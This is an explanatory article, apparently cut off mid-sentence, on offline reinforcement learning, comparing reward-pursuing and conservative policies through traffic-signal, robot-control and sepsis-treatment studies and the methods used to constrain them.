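# Reward-pursuing and conservative offline policies, and how people judge them in use

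## Offline training, deployment and the supervisor's score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, numbers that score the consequences of its actions. The program usually learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns from a fixed set of experience that a person or another controller produced earlier, and it does not act in the world during training. It then goes into use, often with a person watching who can object to its actions.

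Whoever trains such a program has to decide how far it may depart from the behaviour in the records. Training can let the program pursue the highest reward it predicts, or keep it close to the recorded behaviour. The resulting programs act differently in use, and the people watching them do not all prefer the same one.

### A traffic light and its logs

This section uses a single road junction to introduce its terms. Signal engineers distinguish three types of controller. Fixed-time controllers follow a timetable regardless of traffic. Actuated controllers use detectors and simple rules to lengthen or shorten a green light. Adaptive controllers keep adjusting to measured or predicted traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) classes reinforcement learning as adaptive and lists problems that still hinder its use on real streets.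 Suppose a city has run a fixed-time controller at the junction for a year and logged an entry every ten seconds.

*Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a junction using traffic data from Hangzhou. The *state* is the information the controller has at a given moment, here the queues in the incoming lanes and the current phase, meaning which directions have green. The *action* is the phase for the next interval. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state, and the *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recorded data, in this case the old timetable.

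The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to each interval. Suppose it is one point minus 0.01 for every waiting car, so an interval with 15 waiting cars earns 0.85. The designers have to choose this formula, because the mathematics does not determine it. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision. The junction is an example, because a formula that counts only cars gives no weight to people waiting to cross on foot.

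Adding up the rewards of one episode, say a morning at the junction, gives the *environment return*. During training most methods use a discounted version, in which each later reward counts for a little less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten intervals away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

A *Q-value* is the predicted future reward of taking a given action in a given state and following some policy afterwards. Learning Q-values would be slow if the program had to wait for the end of every morning to find out what an action was worth. The Bellman equation, which most of these methods rest on, avoids the wait. The value of acting now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows:

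$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and the expectation averages over chance in the traffic. Training uses this equation to update the program's estimates. Suppose the log holds an interval with reward 0.85, and the program currently estimates the Q-value of the best action in the next state at 8.0. The target is then 0.85 + 0.9 × 8.0 = 8.05. If the program's estimate for the recorded action is 7.5, training moves it up towards 8.05. The program repeats this over the whole log to shrink the squared gap between estimates and targets. The finished policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

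That recipe, with nothing added, produces a *reward-pursuing policy*, named for its training objective, not for the reward it earns in use. Its weakness is that the maximum in the formula covers every phase the light could show, including phases the timetable never chose in that state. The Q-value of such an *out-of-data action* is a guess that no entry in the log can correct.

### Why anyone trains this way

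A traffic-signal controller could in principle learn at a real junction, though it would cause some severe jams. Mistakes elsewhere could do more harm. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard examples, in which trial and error could risk a patient's health, damage expensive industrial plant or endanger road users. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) discuss the medical case in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and letting a half-trained one do so is out of the question, but hospitals already hold treatment histories in which the physicians' decisions can serve as the recorded actions.

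Records of mediocre control are also plentiful, and researchers hope to learn better policies from them. For its traffic-signal tests, *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generated training data by running a fixed-time controller on simulated grids of 12 junctions in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou, and added data from two better controllers for comparison. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trained a policy for holding buses at stops, to keep them from bunching together, on records of buses running without holding. Once the training data exceeded five episodes, the variation in the gaps between buses mostly stayed below 120 seconds, about as good as with far more data. This suggests that a small amount of data may be enough. However, for each amount the study reported the best of several training settings, chosen by the variation each one produced,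 and an operator with only the log could not have made that choice.

### What changes on deployment

An offline learner has to answer "what if" questions, because a new policy can beat the timetable only by departing from it. Levine and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty of the field. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases a model meets in use resemble those it trained on. A policy breaks that assumption because its actions help determine which states come next.

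At the junction, the new controller might hold the main road's green a little longer than the timetable ever did. The side-road queue could then grow to 40 cars, although in the log it never exceeds 25. The controller has no information about this state, and if it chooses badly, the queue grows again. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this mismatch between logged and encountered states by its usual name, distributional shift.

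Levine and colleagues present a known result on how quickly mistakes can accumulate in offline learning, even when the data are labelled with the best action in every recorded state. If the learner errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, and an episode lasts H steps, the best possible guarantee for the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner can instead run its policy and obtain correct labels in the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to one that grows with Hε. For an error rate of 1 per cent and an episode of 100 steps, those terms are 100 and 1. These are worst-case bounds, and many systems will do far better than the first. The gap comes entirely from states the data never covered, because a policy that strays into one has no guarantee of recovering.

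Classical offline training has no built-in remedy for this. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) write in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the field has treated the trained policy as a final decision rule and has not made correcting errors through further experience part of the objective. The dominant response has been to treat everything outside the data pessimistically.

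### The claim about supervisors

Li and colleagues studied deployment from the viewpoint of the *supervisor*, the person watching. They imagined a team that has trained several policies offline, with different methods and settings, and must pick one from this *candidate set*. They make a three-part claim about what the team should expect.

Reward-pursuing policies, trained without constraints, may take actions that people consider dangerous, and the supervisor will then give those policies low scores.

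*Conservative policies* are trained with an explicit constraint or penalty that favours actions well supported by the data. They may earn less environment return, and "radical experts may not like them". Anyone can measure the return by running the policy and adding up the rewards, but whether people dislike the policy depends on who is watching. Ni and colleagues expect lower return because classical methods tie improvement to the quality of the behaviour in the dataset, so a policy tends not to learn good actions that the data lack.

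Nobody knows before deployment which policy will score best. A developer can test an image classifier on labelled pictures held out from training, because they come from the same source as the rest. Holding out a month of the junction's log does not help in the same way, because that month records the states the timetable led to, and the new policy will lead to others.

The first two parts are only claims about what *may* happen, and Li and colleagues use the whole passage to motivate a method for choosing among policies. They then tested it in simulation, with a trained program in place of the human supervisor.

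### The online score

To compare policies in use, Li and colleagues define an *online score*. For discrete actions, such as a choice among phases, it is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,\pi(s_t)) \;-\; \alpha_2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_t)\neq \pi^{E}(s_t)\}\Big]$$

The first sum is the undiscounted environment return over an episode of at most T steps. In the second, π(s) is the action the policy takes and πᴱ(s) is the action the supervisor would have taken in the same state. The indicator **1** equals one where the two actions differ and zero where they agree, so the second sum is a *disagreement count*. It compares actions in the states the deployed policy reaches, including unusual ones. The positive weights α₁ and α₂ set how much each sum matters.

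In an invented example, each policy controls the junction for a morning of 1,000 intervals. The reward-pursuing policy earns a return of 950, which under the reward above means an average of five cars waiting. The conservative policy earns 880, which means an average of twelve. A supervisor used to the old timetable disagrees with the reward-pursuing policy 540 times and with the conservative one 90 times. Li and colleagues chose the weights α₁ = 1/1000 and α₂ = 1/1800 for their traffic task. With those weights, the reward-pursuing policy scores 950/1000 − 540/1800 = 0.65, and the conservative policy scores higher, at 880/1000 − 90/1800 = 0.83.

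Other supervisors rank the policies in the opposite order. One may have the same habits as the first supervisor but mind departures from them only a tenth as much. Another may mind departures just as much but have bolder habits that resemble the reward-pursuing policy.

| Supervisor | Disagreements: reward-pursuing / conservative | Score: reward-pursuing | Score: conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable habits, strict | 540 / 90 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
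| Timetable habits, lenient | 540 / 90 | 0.92 | 0.875 |
| Bold habits, strict | 90 / 540 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

For the two supervisors with timetable habits, which policy scores higher depends on the penalty for each disagreement. The conservative policy earns 70 fewer points of return but avoids 450 disagreements, so it scores higher whenever the penalty is more than about 0.16 points, the equivalent of 16 cars waiting through one interval. The strict supervisor's weights set the penalty at 0.56 points, or 56 cars.

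If the controller's actions are continuous, such as the length of a green in seconds, they will almost never match the supervisor's exactly, and the count would include nearly every step. Li and colleagues therefore count a step only when the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a tolerance τ. With τ = 9, a green of 32 seconds against the supervisor's 30 is not counted, since the squared gap is 4. Greens of 34 and 90 seconds both count as disagreements, with equal weight.

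The count of disagreements between policy and operator is a crude measure of danger. Li and colleagues introduce the penalty in response to safety concerns, with an operator on hand to see that the policy does nothing dangerous, but the count records only that two actions differ. A disagreement does not show that harm would follow, so harm has to be measured separately. If a signal controller gives the side road its green ten seconds before the operator would have, the count rises by one even if the queue clears without incident. If the controller and operator both neglect a crowded pedestrian crossing, the count stays at zero.

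### Three things called caution

The word "conservative" invites a misreading, because people use caution to mean at least three different properties of a policy.

Being conservative can mean staying near the data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that pessimistic training tends to favour policies whose whole course stays within what the data cover. Choosing a familiar action at each step isn't enough to ensure this. If a safety intervention cut some recordings short, a familiar action can lead to states that the recordings don't show. Staying near the data also doesn't guarantee that a policy is good. If the old signal timetable let the side-road queue spill back across the previous junction every evening, a policy that stays near the log may well do the same.

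Caution can also mean keeping a measured hazard under a limit. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, state the usual problem as maximising expected return while keeping expected cumulative cost ≤ κ and distance from the behaviour policy ≤ ε. The cost is a separate recorded signal, for instance one point for every interval in which a queue blocks the previous junction. Because their data contain both safe and unsafe trajectories, a policy can stay close to the behaviour policy and still exceed the cost limit. The cost limit bounds only the expected total, so a policy can meet it and still commit a violation at a particular moment. Some methods therefore check, for each state, whether any policy could avoid every later violation. These approaches all require a record of the hazard, and Bista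 (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that offline training can produce an unsafe policy when the data are biased or the safety labels are missing.

The remaining sense is a dislike of variable outcomes. One traffic-signal plan might delay drivers by 40 seconds every day, and another by 30 seconds on nine days out of ten and 100 seconds on the tenth. The second has the lower average delay, 37 seconds, but a planner who judges plans by their worst tenth of days would choose the first. Conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, expresses this preference mathematically. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) write in *One Risk to Rule Them All* that most offline methods ignore such variability and optimise the average.

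Rigter and colleagues give a one-step example in which the chosen action depends on how the learner handles missing data and risk. A learner that relies on plain value estimates chooses an action of 1, which lies outside the data. Among recorded actions, 0.4 has the best expected result, but its outcomes vary widely, and a learner that judges actions by their worst 10 per cent of outcomes chooses −0.35. Their own method uses one penalty to address both missing data and variable outcomes. It trains several models of the environment and penalises actions whose predicted outcomes vary, whether because the environment is noisy or because the models' predictions differ where data are scarce.

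The conservative policies that Li and colleagues discuss are cautious in that they stay near the data. A supervisor who calls an action dangerous more likely means that it could cause harm than that it is far from the data. Such a policy will therefore reassure the supervisor only to the extent that whoever produced the data was already avoiding that harm.

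## How training without a constraint leads to dangerous actions

A reward-pursuing policy can choose a dangerous action for two reasons. Its value estimate may be wrong, so that a poor action looks like the best one available. Or the estimate may be right, but the reward leaves out something the supervisor cares about, such as the people waiting to cross at the junction. Adding records of the actions missing from the training data would correct a wrong estimate, but no amount of data would correct a reward that leaves something out.

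### How the maximum selects errors

Suppose that in some state the log covers one action well and five others hardly at all. Each of the five is truly worth 10 points of future reward. The program estimates their Q-values from loosely similar cases, and its estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the five estimates averages about 15.8. Training uses that maximum, so it overestimates by about 5.8 points on average. The highest estimate exceeds the true value 31 times in 32.

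Now suppose the well-covered action is worth 12, which the program estimates accurately because the action appears so often in the log. This action is the best choice, but there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the five guesses exceeds 12. Whenever that happens, the policy chooses an action worth 10 instead.

The loss is small here only because the example centres the guesses on the true values. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the unrealistic values that training assigns to unfamiliar actions *extrapolation error*. They note that without data near an action, its estimate may be arbitrarily bad, so the action with an estimated value of 15.8 could be disastrous.

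The Bellman update then passes the error on. An overestimate in the state that follows raises the estimate here, even if the log covers the action here perfectly well. Suppose the same situation recurs at every state, with a discount factor of 0.99, and call the accumulated error in a Q-value *e*. The maximum in the next state is too high by the 5.8 that selection adds there, plus the *e* that the Q-values there already carry:

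$$e = 0.99\,(5.8 + e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{0.99 \times 5.8}{1 - 0.99} \approx 574$$

An action worth 10 is eventually estimated at about 584. This is a bad case because it assumes new errors at every state and no well-covered stretches where the data would limit the overestimation. In a real log, the overestimation is uneven, which is worse for the ranking of actions. An action that leads to poorly covered states accumulates more error than one that leads back to well-covered states, so the policy comes to favour actions that lead to the states with the least data.

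If no step can earn more than one point, no true Q-value can exceed 100 at this discount, so training can cap the estimates there. This removes the most absurd values but doesn't put the actions back in the right order.

### Why trial and error repairs this and a fixed log cannot

A program that learns online soon tries the action it values at 15.8, and the rewards it receives lower that estimate towards the true value of 10. It then tries the action valued at 12.5, and after more trials the action worth 12 has the highest estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful in online learning, because they lead the program to explore where it has the least data.

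During offline training, the policy doesn't try the actions it prefers, so the log gains no new data about them. An overestimate of an action's value therefore goes uncorrected, and each further pass through the data spreads it to more states. Online training can correct the overestimate, but the learner discovers that an action is dangerous by taking it.

### The experiments on a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that trains one neural network to estimate Q-values and another to choose the action with the highest estimate. In each of three experiments, a DDPG program learned from data without ever controlling the robot.

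The first dataset was the full record of a separate DDPG program's million-step run, with heavy random noise added to its actions so that it would cover many situations. For the second, two programs trained side by side. One controlled the robot, and both learned from the growing record of what it did. The third was a million steps from a program that had already learned the task.

The offline learner did much worse than the program that produced the data in all three settings. The side-by-side result is the most informative because both programs used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. The two programs started from different initial policies, and only one could test its own choices. On the expert's data, the offline learner soon began to take actions the expert never took. Its predicted values diverged and it failed to learn the task, even though all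 its examples were good. Its value estimates were also highly unstable on the noisy, varied dataset, despite that dataset's broad coverage.

Fujimoto and colleagues then tried batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the policy to actions resembling those in the data. They ran it on the same three kinds of dataset, and on a harder one of 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and with heavy noise otherwise. BCQ matched or beat the policy behind the data in every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. Copying the recorded actions beat it only where the data came from an expert acting without added noise. The comparison with DDPG doesn't fully isolate the effect of the constraint, because BCQ also trains two value estimates and leans towards the lower one. However, the diagnosis is also supported by a proof that, in a finite problem where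 every action has one definite result, the log gives exact values for a policy if and only if that policy never leaves the recorded state-action pairs.

Later work has mostly extended these older results. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) moved the test to Atari video games, where the player chooses from a short list of actions, and used data from a single behaviour policy. The algorithms of the time did worse than both that policy and a standard online learner, and the best performers among them also had stable value estimates. The failure can therefore occur without continuous actions, though a longer list of options makes it worse. In the example above, increasing the number of guesses from five to 25 raises the average overestimate from 5.8 to about 9.8.

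### Accurate values for an incomplete reward

Even with perfect Q-values, the junction controller would never give pedestrians a green light if its reward counted only cars. Suppose one green interval for the crossing holds up eight extra cars. This lowers the reward by 0.08 points, and serving the pedestrians adds nothing to it. Better data would only make the estimate of that loss more precise.

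Designers leave things out of the reward for practical reasons. Li and colleagues observe that reward terms for safety and ethics take a great deal of engineering to write, and that passengers in a self-driving car may differ over how to weigh comfort against speed. On one of their robot tasks, the candidate with the highest predicted value earned slightly more reward than the best-scoring candidate but drew 554 disagreements an episode, compared with 59, so low reward cannot explain the disagreements.

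Running the policy is a simple way to tell the two faults apart. If it earns far less reward than its Q-values predicted, the estimates were wrong. If it earns what they predicted and the supervisor still objects, the problem is the reward, or possibly the supervisor's judgment.

More data does not always correct wrong estimates. Another year of the same signal timetable adds no information about phases the timetable never chose. And if the log lacks a variable that influenced the original decisions, the estimates can be wrong even for common actions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a medical example. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so a learner without data on how sick they were may wrongly estimate that the treatment causes the deaths. A longer log would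 only increase confidence in this estimate unless it also included the missing variable. Some variables are hard to record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that cannot be recorded electronically. Software may then recommend more fluid while the clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

### Learned treatment for sepsis

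Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. In its severe form, septic shock, blood pressure falls so far that fluids alone cannot restore it, and doctors add *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. Hospitals record both treatments in detail, which has made sepsis a popular problem for offline reinforcement learning.

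Gottesman and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. The reward was positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the estimated value of treating them was low. The data included no comparable patients whom doctors had left untreated, so the algorithm assigned a higher value to withholding treatment without any record of the outcome.

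The arithmetic of the five guesses also applies in this hospital example, except that the unfamiliar action could be chosen without a large overestimate because the familiar actions had well-documented poor outcomes. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a 2019 study with a similar explanation, in which rare actions for severely ill patients have high but noisy values.

Two other results from Gottesman and colleagues show how weakly the data constrained these policies. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and trained a policy. When they repeated the process with different random starts for the sorting, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices. They also estimated a policy's value with a model of patients fitted to the records. On their scale, the physicians' treatment was worth about 30, which matches the 21 per cent of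 patients who died. The estimates for the learned policy were as high as 70, even though a value of 50 already meant no deaths.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained on hospital records (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). The training data covered 17,083 patients in Boston (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). The system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and suggests one of five dose levels for fluid and one of five for vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its choices were worth more on average than the clinicians', and found the lowest mortality among patients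 whose actual doses matched its advice.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the method and examined its recommendations for individual patients. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours, while their version of the system recommended no treatment. They attributed this partly to the reward, which was +100 for a patient alive after 90 days and −100 for a death. It included no reward for keeping blood pressure up before then, and they argued that a system trained on it could not learn the connection between blood pressure and the drugs that raise it.

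The system's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter and colleagues had used a model of their own on a much smaller set of patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and that one patient's chart proves nothing about a policy. The patient was also an odd choice, because the human doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little change in dose. The developers described the system as a proof of concept, far from ready for use on patients.

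They also defended the reward. They argued that survival is what matters to patients, and that plenty of evidence shows treatments that improve short-term measures such as blood pressure or urine output can worsen survival. So a term that the supervisor wants in the reward may have been left out for good reason. Nobody can settle this from the charts alone, because the dispute is partly about whether the supervisor's own short-term targets serve the patient.

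Their other point, which bears directly on the overestimation problem, was that they had limited the AI Clinician to actions that human clinicians took relatively often. The AI Clinician is therefore mildly constrained rather than purely reward-pursuing. In 513 of its 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time, but in the remaining third they had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less.

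### Which recommendations experts called hazardous

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, examined a different policy, a neural-network version they adapted from earlier work by the same group. They looked for sudden changes in vasopressor dose. The most common of these drugs has a half-life of seconds or minutes, and clinicians adjust its dose gradually because an abrupt change can sharply raise or lower blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. The largest change the policy could make within one four-hour block was from no drug to the highest dose level, or back.

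In the records of 2,160 test patients, clinicians had made such a jump in dose for 2.6 per cent, while the learned policy recommended one for 35 per cent. The reward counted survival, organ function and lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), but not the speed of a dose change. The policy also had no direct measure of how much a new dose differed from the previous one.

Jia and colleagues added that measure to the patient's state and added a penalty for the largest jumps to the training formula. The share of patients with a jump fell to 7.9 per cent. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each change helped. It also doesn't show whether the jumps came from an incomplete reward or a poor estimate of their effects, though both probably contributed. If abrupt changes kill patients, a reward for survival should eventually reflect the harm, but clinicians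 made such changes so rarely that the log held little evidence of their effects.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician itself, with several of its developers on the team. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the work began when Jia noticed that no fixed rule stopped the system from making obviously dangerous decisions. Clinical experts defined four:

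- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure;
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure;
- giving no fluid when both blood pressure and central venous pressure, a rough guide to fluid volume, are low;
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient who has normal blood pressure and already carries too much fluid.

Clinicians left blood pressure essentially untreated at 54 per cent of the 29,089 points in the data where its mean was below 55. The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than clinicians did in three of the four scenarios, and did not differ significantly from them in the fourth, which combines low blood pressure and low venous pressure. Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a clinician in the training data had made one of the four hazardous decisions, and retrained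 the system.

| | Clinicians | Learned policy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues: patients with a maximum dose jump, of 2,160 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Jia and colleagues: estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |
| Festor and colleagues: hazardous decisions, of 984,269 | 21,489 (2.2%) | 20,079 (2.0%) | 18,929 (1.9%) |
| Festor and colleagues: estimated value | 0 | 99.5 | 90 |

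The two analyses suggest opposite answers on whether learned treatment is more dangerous than human treatment, but they tested different policies for different hazards, and only the AI Clinician had its rare actions removed in advance. Festor and colleagues did not count sudden dose changes, so their result does not contradict the 35 per cent figure. They also concede that some of the clinicians' "hazardous" decisions were deliberate. A doctor may choose to leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient, or to raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages, and the data do not always record why.

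In the analysis by Jia and colleagues, retraining the policy for safety appears to have removed about three-quarters of its estimated advantage over the clinicians. But those estimates come from a model fitted to the same records, so some of the lost advantage may never have existed. The values in the other analysis are even more doubtful. If the original scale of +100 for survival and −100 for death still applied, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient lived. As Festor and colleagues explain, part of the fall from 99.5 to 90 also occurred simply because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not.

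Penalties of this kind can address only hazards that are known and recorded. Festor and colleagues attached theirs to decisions in the log, and a dangerous action that no clinician took has no log entry to penalize. Changing the reward therefore leaves actions outside the data as uncertain as before.

### Newer evidence from physicians

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* judges that most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective, and considers decision support appropriate at this stage, but not unsupervised use. *Medical world models* (2026) says that any policy learned from a simulated patient should account for uncertainty, be clinically plausible, and pass a prospective test.

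In the most recent study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), physicians made treatment decisions with advice from a learned model. The model shares its final step with the AI Clinician, a different system. It uses the outcomes of similar past patients to predict the risk of death under each of twelve treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest predicted risk.

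For 6,928 patients outside the training data, the policy's recommendations had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions. This advantage disappeared for complex patients, including those for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely. Choosing the lowest of several uncertain predictions would produce that pattern, but Sivaraman and colleagues did not test what caused it.

In one study, five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for a set of complex written cases, and 228 critical-care physicians in the United States then each worked through up to six of them. Always following the single recommended treatment would have been optimal in only 31.8 per cent of decisions. Unaided physicians chose optimally in 47.1 per cent, and those who saw the recommendation and decided for themselves did so in 56.3 per cent, although the difference between these two groups was not statistically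 significant. The cases were deliberately hard, and a rating below optimal does not mean that the experts thought a treatment dangerous.

Physicians who saw the advice chose the recommended plan in 26.8 per cent of decisions, while unaided physicians chose the same plan in 8.0 per cent. The increase was not reliably smaller when the advice was poor, so physicians did not simply filter out the bad advice. Many chose a dose next to the recommended one, which seems to have helped. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring plans were far more often optimal than plans further away.

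## Adding a constraint: the methods and what they cost

Offline methods guard against overestimated Q-values by keeping the policy close to actions whose outcomes are in the log. Some penalise unusual actions directly. Others lower the Q-values of those actions, leave them out of training, or reduce the predicted reward wherever a model of the environment is unreliable. Each method has a setting for constraint strength, and a poor choice can greatly reduce the policy's reward.

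### A penalty for unusual actions

TD3+BC adds one term to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to copy the recorded actions. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SelfBC*, write its objective for the policy as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \beta\,(\pi(s)-a)^2\,\big]$$

where 𝒟 is the log and a is the recorded action. A larger β holds the policy closer to the log. The original version of TD3+BC instead multiplies the Q-value by a setting called α, so there a larger number makes the policy bolder.

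Suppose the logged green light lasts 30 seconds, and the predicted value rises by one point for every second beyond that. The objective is then highest at 1/(2β) extra seconds, which is half a second with β = 1, 10 seconds with β = 0.05, and 100 seconds with β = 0.005. The penalty discourages departures from the log but doesn't cap them, so a steeper error in the Q-values would push the policy further at every setting of β.

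The penalty can also favor actions that never appear in the log. Liu and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, it depends only on the distance between the policy's action and the *average* recorded action in that state. If operators gave the side road 20 seconds on half the occasions and 60 seconds on the other half, the penalty is smallest at 40 seconds, which they never used.

ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC, applies a penalty while training the Q-values as well. Its target for a recorded step is

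$$r + \gamma\,\big[\,Q(s',\pi(s')) - \beta_c\,(\pi(s')-a')^2\,\big]$$

where a′ is the action the log shows in the next state, and a larger β_c is stricter. A state now looks less valuable if the policy would depart from the log once it got there, so the penalty also discourages actions that lead to later departures.

### What a tight penalty costs

Liu and colleagues trained TD3+BC with nine values of β, from the standard 1 down to 0.005, on 12 datasets from D4RL, a widely used benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. As they lowered β, the policies moved steadily further from the recorded actions, and their scores rose at first and then fell. Training was stable at high values of β, but the policies closely resembled the recorded behaviour. Policies trained with very low values often collapsed.

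D4RL scores put a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. On recordings of a half-trained hopping robot, TD3+BC at its standard setting scored 59.3. ReBRAC scored 102.0 on the same recordings, so the data could support much better behaviour than TD3+BC learned from them. The loss depends heavily on who produced the data:

| Average score | TD3+BC | ReBRAC | TD3+SelfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets from half-trained policies | 63.1 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
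| Six datasets that include expert behaviour | 102.3 | 106.3 | 105.1 |

The standard penalty lost 16 to 20 points with mediocre data but only three or four with expert data, where departing from the expert could gain little. These gaps somewhat overstate the penalty's effect, because ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, larger batches and more tuning.

Liu and colleagues' method, TD3+SelfBC, penalises the policy's distance from a moving reference. The reference starts as a policy already trained with an ordinary penalised method, then slowly follows the policy in training. This lets the policy move far from the logged data, but only in small steps. The reference's speed still needs tuning, because the policy drifts too far and its score drops if the reference moves too fast, and it learns little if the reference moves too slowly. Results also depend on the starting policy. On data from a half-trained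 two-legged walker, five runs from different starting policies averaged 85.7 with a standard deviation of 17.9, while five runs from one starting policy, hand-picked for its performance, averaged 99.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

All these scores measure environment return. A supervisor who shares the habits in the log would disagree with the policy more often as β falls, and might prefer a higher β than the one that scores best.

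### Copying the better actions more often

A policy can also improve on the log by copying it selectively. Suppose the log has 100 entries for one state. In 97 of them the controller took a cautious action, with an average outcome of 16 points, and in three it took a bold action, with an average of 21. Weighted imitation chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$f(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/T\big)$$

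where f is the action's frequency in the log and T is the temperature. A lower temperature makes the policy bolder. The same formula solves an explicit trade-off: it maximises expected value minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Preference training of language models commonly uses this trade-off too.

| Temperature | Share of bold actions | Mean reward if bold is worth 21 | Mean reward if bold is worth 11 |
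|---|---|---|---|
| Log as recorded | 3% | 16.15 | 15.85 |
| 5 | 8% | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 27% | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 82% | 20.1 | 11.9 |

If the bold action really is worth 21, a high temperature wastes most of the available gain. At a temperature of 5, the policy earns only a quarter of a point more than the controller that produced the log.

In the last column, the 21 was luck and the bold action is worth only 11. The policy's choices are the same, because it is trained on the same log, but now every step towards the bold action loses reward. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average of three entries will be at least 10 points too high about 4 per cent of the time, and a log that covers thousands of states will contain many such flukes. Staying within the data doesn't prevent this error, because the bold action is in the data.

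An action that never appears in the data has a frequency of zero, so its probability stays zero at any temperature. This family of methods is attractive because the policy can't choose such an action on a wild guess about its value, but it also can't choose the action when it really is the best one.

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) describes the form most methods use. Each recorded action gets a weight of exp(η(Q − V)), capped at some maximum, where V is the value of the state and η is the inverse of the temperature. A larger η makes the policy bolder, while the cap limits how far one entry that looks excellent can dominate. At a temperature of 1, with V as the plain average of the logged values, a cap of 20 would cut the bold share in the example from 82 to 42 per cent.

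Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains its policy in this way, and keeps out-of-data actions out of the value estimates as well. In the Bellman target, it replaces the value of the best next action with a state value V that it fits only to recorded actions, by minimising

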